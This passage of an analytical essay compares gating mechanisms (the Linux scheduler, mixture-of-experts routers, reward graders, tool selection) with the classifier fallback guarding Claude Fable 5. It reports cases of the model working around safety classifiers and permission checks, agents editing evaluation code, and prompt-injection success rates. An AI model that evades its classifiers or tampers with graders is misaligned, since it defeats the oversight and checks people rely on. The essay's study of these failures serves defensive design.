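Measuring processor time also adds little overhead. The processor passes from one program to another only at a switch, so one reading per switch is enough. In the Linux repair, this added about 80 processor cycles to a step that already took about 1,560, and the programs completed as much work as before. Taking a reading every time a program called on the operating system would have added much more overhead, 20–47% on one short call that Tsafrir and colleagues measured.

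Fair use meant equal time for programs with equal priority, which engineers could check. They still had to decide whether to divide the time among programs or among users. If one user runs nine programs and another runs one, equal time per program gives the first user 90% of the processor. Linux can instead divide the time equally between users first, which gives each of them half.

Interactivity is hard to define in terms of processor use. Tsafrir and colleagues argue that a film player and a background calculation can have identical patterns of running and pausing, so a scheduler can't distinguish them by those patterns alone. They suggest monitoring how programs interact with the devices people use.

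## Whether a gate needs protection as a security boundary

Tsafrir and colleagues could repair the Linux scheduler because they could measure how much processor time each program used and compare it with an equal share. Whether a similar repair would work for another gate depends on what that gate reads and who can change it.

| Gate | What it reads | Who can change that | Source of influence | Evidence of takeover | Remedy that worked |
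|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shards | Each shard's inputs, many from the same brain | Other shards, by steering plans and attention | Component | Argued for, not observed | None tested |
| Personal rules | The person's view of whether today is an exception | The interest that wants the exception | Component | Argued for, with indirect evidence | One binding choice for a whole series |
| Reward inputs | What the reward function observes | The agent | Agent | Observed in small simulations and coding tasks | A grader out of the agent's reach; short-sighted training |
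| Router in use | The hidden state | Earlier experts, attention steps, whoever writes the prompt | Outsider's input; possibly a component | Outsiders changed refusals; no observed takeover by an expert | None tested against experts |
| Router in training | The hidden state | The training process, or a publisher | Training; a part that an outsider supplies | Observed shifts in control, but not takeover in the strict sense | Balancing bias; RASA; SafeMoE |
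| Choice of tools | Names and descriptions | Each tool's author | A part that an outsider supplies | Observed in experiments, mostly by outsiders | Standard fields, if someone checks them |
| Test or real use | The prompt and the model's own reasoning | The prompt's author and the model | Agent | One good candidate, with no proof of a motive | Training that makes the label matter less |
| Scheduler | When each program ran and paused | The programs | Component | Observed and measured | Exact accounting, with no favour for pausing |

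In all eight cases, something under the gate's control, or someone who gains from its choice, can change what the gate reads. Access to the gating signal therefore can't explain why some gates failed badly and others did not. The effort or loss involved in producing a favourable signal explains more. Praising a tool in its description takes its author almost no effort, and until engineers repaired the scheduler, a program lost almost nothing by pausing briefly.

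The clearest observations of takeover come from cases with an agreed baseline, such as an equal share of the processor or whether an agent really did its task. Shards and experts have no such baseline, so the lack of observed takeovers among them is only weak evidence that they don't happen.

### The reference monitor

In 1972, James Anderson wrote the *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to be able to share a computer. The study proposed that every attempt by a program to reach a file or device should go through a single checker, the reference monitor. The monitor looks up whether the user's program may use the file or device, then allows or blocks the attempt. Anderson required the monitor to be tamperproof, to run on every attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

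A router is tamperproof only in the narrow sense that nothing changes its weights while the model is running. Earlier experts still help produce the hidden state it takes as input, and Kim and colleagues found that fine-tuning could redirect harmful requests without changing the router's weights. Anderson's monitor avoids this problem by relying on facts that the operating system records itself and that a program can't change by describing itself differently, such as which user started it.

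An implicit classification has no separate mechanism to guard. In shard theory, the classification consists of what each shard responds to. When a language model concludes that it is in a simulation, the conclusion may be a sentence in its own reasoning, so anything that influences the reasoning can influence the conclusion.

Routers seem to meet the condition of always being invoked, because they run for every token in every layer that has one. But they don't control everything that passes through the layer. Shared experts process every token regardless of the router's output, and attention moves information between tokens without using the router. Marbut and colleagues' results suggest that refusals come partly from attention, so a refusal need not depend on the router's output. Implicit classifications can fail this condition more completely. For example, Claude Mythos 5 classified its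 situation, but the result hardly affected its behaviour.

Size is harder to use as a test. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, so its routers have about 12.6 million weights, roughly 0.04% of the model. A computer can quickly confirm that nobody has altered these weights since release, but not that they make the right choices, because nobody can say precisely what the right choices are. Lasy and colleagues' written descriptions of experts in gpt-oss-20b predicted only moderately well when those experts would be active.

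Even a gate that met all three of Anderson's conditions could fail. The programs that cheated the Linux scheduler exploited a rule that it applied correctly, without altering or bypassing it. Anderson's conditions protect the mechanism, but a situation classifier also needs evidence that is hard to fake. Ideally, a component could produce favourable evidence only by being in the situation it is meant to indicate.

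### Limiting what a wrong choice can do

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes among its design principles *least privilege*, which holds that every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. Least privilege limits the harm when a gate is wrong, but it doesn't make the gate more accurate.

The difference between reducing a gate's error rate and reducing the harm from each error matters most when someone is trying to cause the error. Suppose a gate wrongly activates a tool with access to company records once in 1,000 requests, and each mistake does 1,000 units of harm. The average harm is 1 unit per request, and halving either the error rate or the harm per mistake reduces it to 0.5. If an attacker learns to cause the mistake every time, the harm rises to 1,000 units per request, and the gate's accuracy on ordinary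 requests no longer helps. Halving the harm per mistake still prevents 500 units per request.

Least privilege suits tools, programs and agents, which an operating system can keep apart. It is hard to apply inside a neural network such as a mixture-of-experts model, where the experts have no permissions and all add to the same hidden state by design. Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise what users share, because anything shared can carry influence or information between them, and the shared hidden state goes against this advice.

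Not every gate needs this much protection. If a router only saves computation, a bad choice produces a slightly worse answer. A gate that decides whether a program can read private files is a security boundary, even if its designer didn't plan it as one. A learned gate's role can also change without anyone deciding to change it. Developers introduced routers to save computation, but refusals turned out to depend partly on a few of the experts that routers select.

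### Isolating the gate

An isolated gate doesn't depend on the good behaviour of the components it controls. In Atinafu and Cohen's tests, agents that edited the evaluation code couldn't change a score calculated with a separate copy of that code. ArmoRM's gate is similarly protected from the answers it weighs.

Protecting a gate from the components it selects means giving it less information. The fixed formula in DeepSeek-V4's first few layers ignores context, and an agent that ignored vendors' descriptions would often choose worse tools. A robot's gate needs data on the arm, even though the active expert affects that data by moving the arm.

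A compromise is to keep the informative signal and compare it with one that the component can't reach. For example, a platform could check a tool's description against the tool's track record, if there is one.

Isolation also doesn't fix a gate's bad rules, as the scheduler shows. Houlamy and colleagues found the same with an isolated grader, where most successful attacks exploited tests that were too weak.

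### Making every component safe

Another approach is to accept that the gate will sometimes be wrong and limit the harm any component can do when active. RASA is the best evidence for this, because most of its benefit remained when Liang and colleagues forced OLMoE to use its original routing. Yong and Bach's remedy for self-jailbreaking worked similarly, by reducing the effect of the model's excuses.

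Checking each component separately isn't enough, because components act together. A single layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B can combine eight of its 128 experts in about 1.4 trillion ways, so a developer can test only a tiny fraction of the combinations. Safer components may also be less useful. RASA, for example, made Qwen3 refuse more harmless questions.

Some components need dangerous abilities to do their job. A company that wants to find flaws in its own software needs a model that can find them, and whether using that model is safe depends on who is asking and why. The system therefore still needs a gate to judge the situation.

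The scheduler is a different kind of counterexample. The film player that Tsafrir and colleagues studied was harmless, and so was the program that drew its pictures. The problem was that they could use so much of the processor without the system recording it, and inspecting either program's purpose would not have revealed this.

### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues prefer designs in which an agent gains nothing by tampering, since a sufficiently capable agent may get past any barrier. The scheduler repair is good evidence for this view. Exact timing alone didn't stop the cheating program, so Tsafrir and colleagues also removed the special treatment for programs that paused often. The program could still pause as often as before, but it gained nothing by doing so.

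But a designer has to know where the incentive comes from. Krueger and colleagues trained learners to consider only immediate reward, then found that copying the most successful learners led them to pursue later reward again. Some feedback involves no incentive. Component B kept itself active without having a goal, and a router can start to select one expert more often because that expert has had more training.

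With tools, the vendor is the one with an incentive to influence the gate. A registry can't stop vendors from wanting customers, but it might change what they earn. Suppose a tool suits 50 of every 100 requests. Agents choose it for 40 suitable requests and no unsuitable ones if its description is plain, and for 48 suitable and 40 unsuitable ones if the description exaggerates. The table gives the vendor's income under three payment schemes.

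| Payment | Plain description | Exaggerated claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per selection | 40 | 88 |
| 1 per success | 40 | 48 |
| 1 per success, minus 1 per failure | 40 | 8 |

A vendor paid only for successes still gains from exaggerating a little, because the exaggeration brings in eight additional suitable requests and the failures cost the vendor nothing. Charging for failures makes the plain description the better choice for the vendor. But someone now has to judge whether each use succeeded, and vendors have a reason to influence that judgement instead.

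### Merging the goals

A system with one goal has no competing goals to keep inactive. Ruthenis expects value compilation to push reflective agents toward having one goal. Similarly, a person who could reconcile what Ainslie calls her interests would have less need for rules or exceptions.

Even when merging goes well, the resulting compromise suits each situation less well than weights chosen for that situation. In the earlier example of a reward model with a gate, the careful answer to a dangerous request scored 0.52 higher than the harmful one when safety had a weight of 0.8. If the model gave safety and helpfulness equal weights for every request, the lead would shrink to 0.10. Some functions, such as sleep and flight from a predator, can't be merged at all.

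A component could also take over the merging of goals, because some of the heuristics Ruthenis describes can influence reflection itself. It could then keep control permanently, since no competitor would remain to take it back. Keeping several goals at least leaves a correction possible.

A system with a single goal still needs to classify situations. The Claude models that broke into real systems seem to have been pursuing only their assigned tasks, but they misjudged which systems they were allowed to attack. This is strong evidence that a unified goal cannot substitute for a reliable gate.

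### A gate between whole models: Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a useful test of these positions because its developer, Anthropic, has published details of a gate in everyday use. Anthropic launched the model in June 2026 alongside Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners. Separate AI systems called classifiers check Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). When a classifier triggers, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the application notifies the user.

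For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes two stages:

1. A probe reads the model's internal activations and screens all traffic.
2. If the probe flags an exchange, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it. The system combines its verdict with the probe's to decide whether to block the exchange.

Running the larger classifier only on flagged traffic saves computation. Compared with blocking everything the probe flags, it also greatly reduces false alarms but lets more harmful exchanges through. Suppose the probe flags 95% of harmful exchanges and 4% of harmless ones, and the classifier then blocks 95% of the harmful exchanges it sees and 10% of the harmless ones. Together they block about 90% of harmful exchanges and 0.4% of harmless ones.

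This gate comes closer to Anderson's conditions than a router does. It is separate from the model that answers, and the probe checks everything. But the classifier can't correct the probe's misses, because they never reach it. A language model is also far too large to verify completely, so Anthropic must rely on testing.

The probe reads activations that Fable 5 produces, much as a router reads a hidden state that experts have helped to write. Those activations may contain information that doesn't appear in the text, which is a good reason to use them. They would become less trustworthy if training rewarded the model for producing activations that the probe classifies as harmless.

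### Errors and the cost of caution

In a test, Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to write software exploits, missing about 0.7%. The flag came after an average of 27 turns, and the model had often done some of the work by then.

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average in ordinary use. This figure includes both correct triggers and false alarms. If 5% of sessions triggered a fallback and one session in 1,000 was harmful, 49 of every 50 fallbacks would occur in harmless sessions even if the classifiers caught every harmful one.

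Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Having another model answer makes such caution easier to justify. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering it and C the cost of diverting a harmless one. Diverting the request is worthwhile if pH is more than (1 − p)C, or

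p > C / (C + H).

Suppose H is 10,000. If diverting means refusing, and a legitimate user loses 10 when refused, the threshold is about 0.1%. If a weaker model answers instead and the user loses only 1, the threshold falls to about 0.01%, assuming the weaker model can't cause the harm itself. The smaller loss also depended on how people used Fable 5. The main developer interface blocked the request by default, and developers had to opt in to automatic fallback or build their own.

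At launch, the gate sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist might rarely have received an answer from Fable 5, while a lawyer might never have noticed the gate.

### How the gate changed

Two days after launch, Anthropic replaced a safeguard against helping other developers build frontier models, which had been invisible to users, with one that visibly passes the request to an Opus model. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic said that invisible safeguards could be narrower and cause very few false positives, but that choosing them had been "the wrong tradeoff". It expected the visible version to cause more false positives.

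Saltzer and Schroeder advised that protection should depend on something easier to keep secret and replace than the design, such as a password. A learned classifier has no password, so a developer who discloses how it works may have to widen the safety margin.

Later in June, the US government imposed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a gap in Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, and Fable 5 didn't return until July 1. Anthropic found that several less capable models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report, so the gap doesn't seem to have exposed any unique ability. The company still trained a new classifier to close the gap, but it flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

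By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update to the biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic had consulted experts, rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch and retrained it on new data. It also checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful research and on dual-use research, which has both beneficial and dangerous applications. Most of the earlier biology fallbacks were therefore probably unnecessary, but Anthropic could establish this only after weeks of further work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design continued to go to another model, by then Claude Opus 5.

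In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, but the safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. Fable 5.1 was allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that attackers are more likely to have only the compiled version. The gate's decision therefore depends partly on what users have, which is harder to fake than a stated purpose. The signal is still imperfect, since anyone can download open-source code.

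These changes also make the system harder to evaluate. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time, so a score measured with them on may soon be out of date. Testing with the classifiers off would measure a model that the public can't use.

### The model on the other side of the gate

The safety of a fallback depends on the model that receives the request. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks did slightly worse in alignment tests than Mythos 5.1 alone. The fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused, though they may have been less able to help with them. The gate reduced the danger from Fable 5.1's abilities, but it also sent requests to models with worse judgement. This supports making every component safe, even in a system with a well-protected gate.

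Tests of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, provide similar evidence. In one set of coding tests, a classifier diverted requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, which handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the requests that Opus 4.8 handled and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The two groups weren't comparable because the classifier chose which requests to divert and may have diverted those containing the most effective attacks. Adding probes that inspected tool results before the model acted on them reduced the overall attack success rate from 9.26% to 2.05%.

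Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught rare cases of the new model working around safety classifiers. These cases and related behaviour, such as working around broken permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The classifier cases are the closest match to internal takeover in this system, because a model under the gate's control was influencing the gate. Anthropic found that the model was trying to complete the user's task and had no independent goal. An ordinary task was enough to lead the model to work around a classifier, so removing a goal of self-preservation would not have prevented these cases.

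For some users, Anthropic replaces part of the classifier's judgement with a check of who they are. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November versions are still one model with two levels of safeguards, and organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This check is closer to Anderson's monitor, which looks up a user's permissions instead of trying to infer a purpose from each request. Its drawback, familiar from access lists, is that legitimate researchers without approval still face the stricter gate and approved users who turn to harmful work face the looser one.
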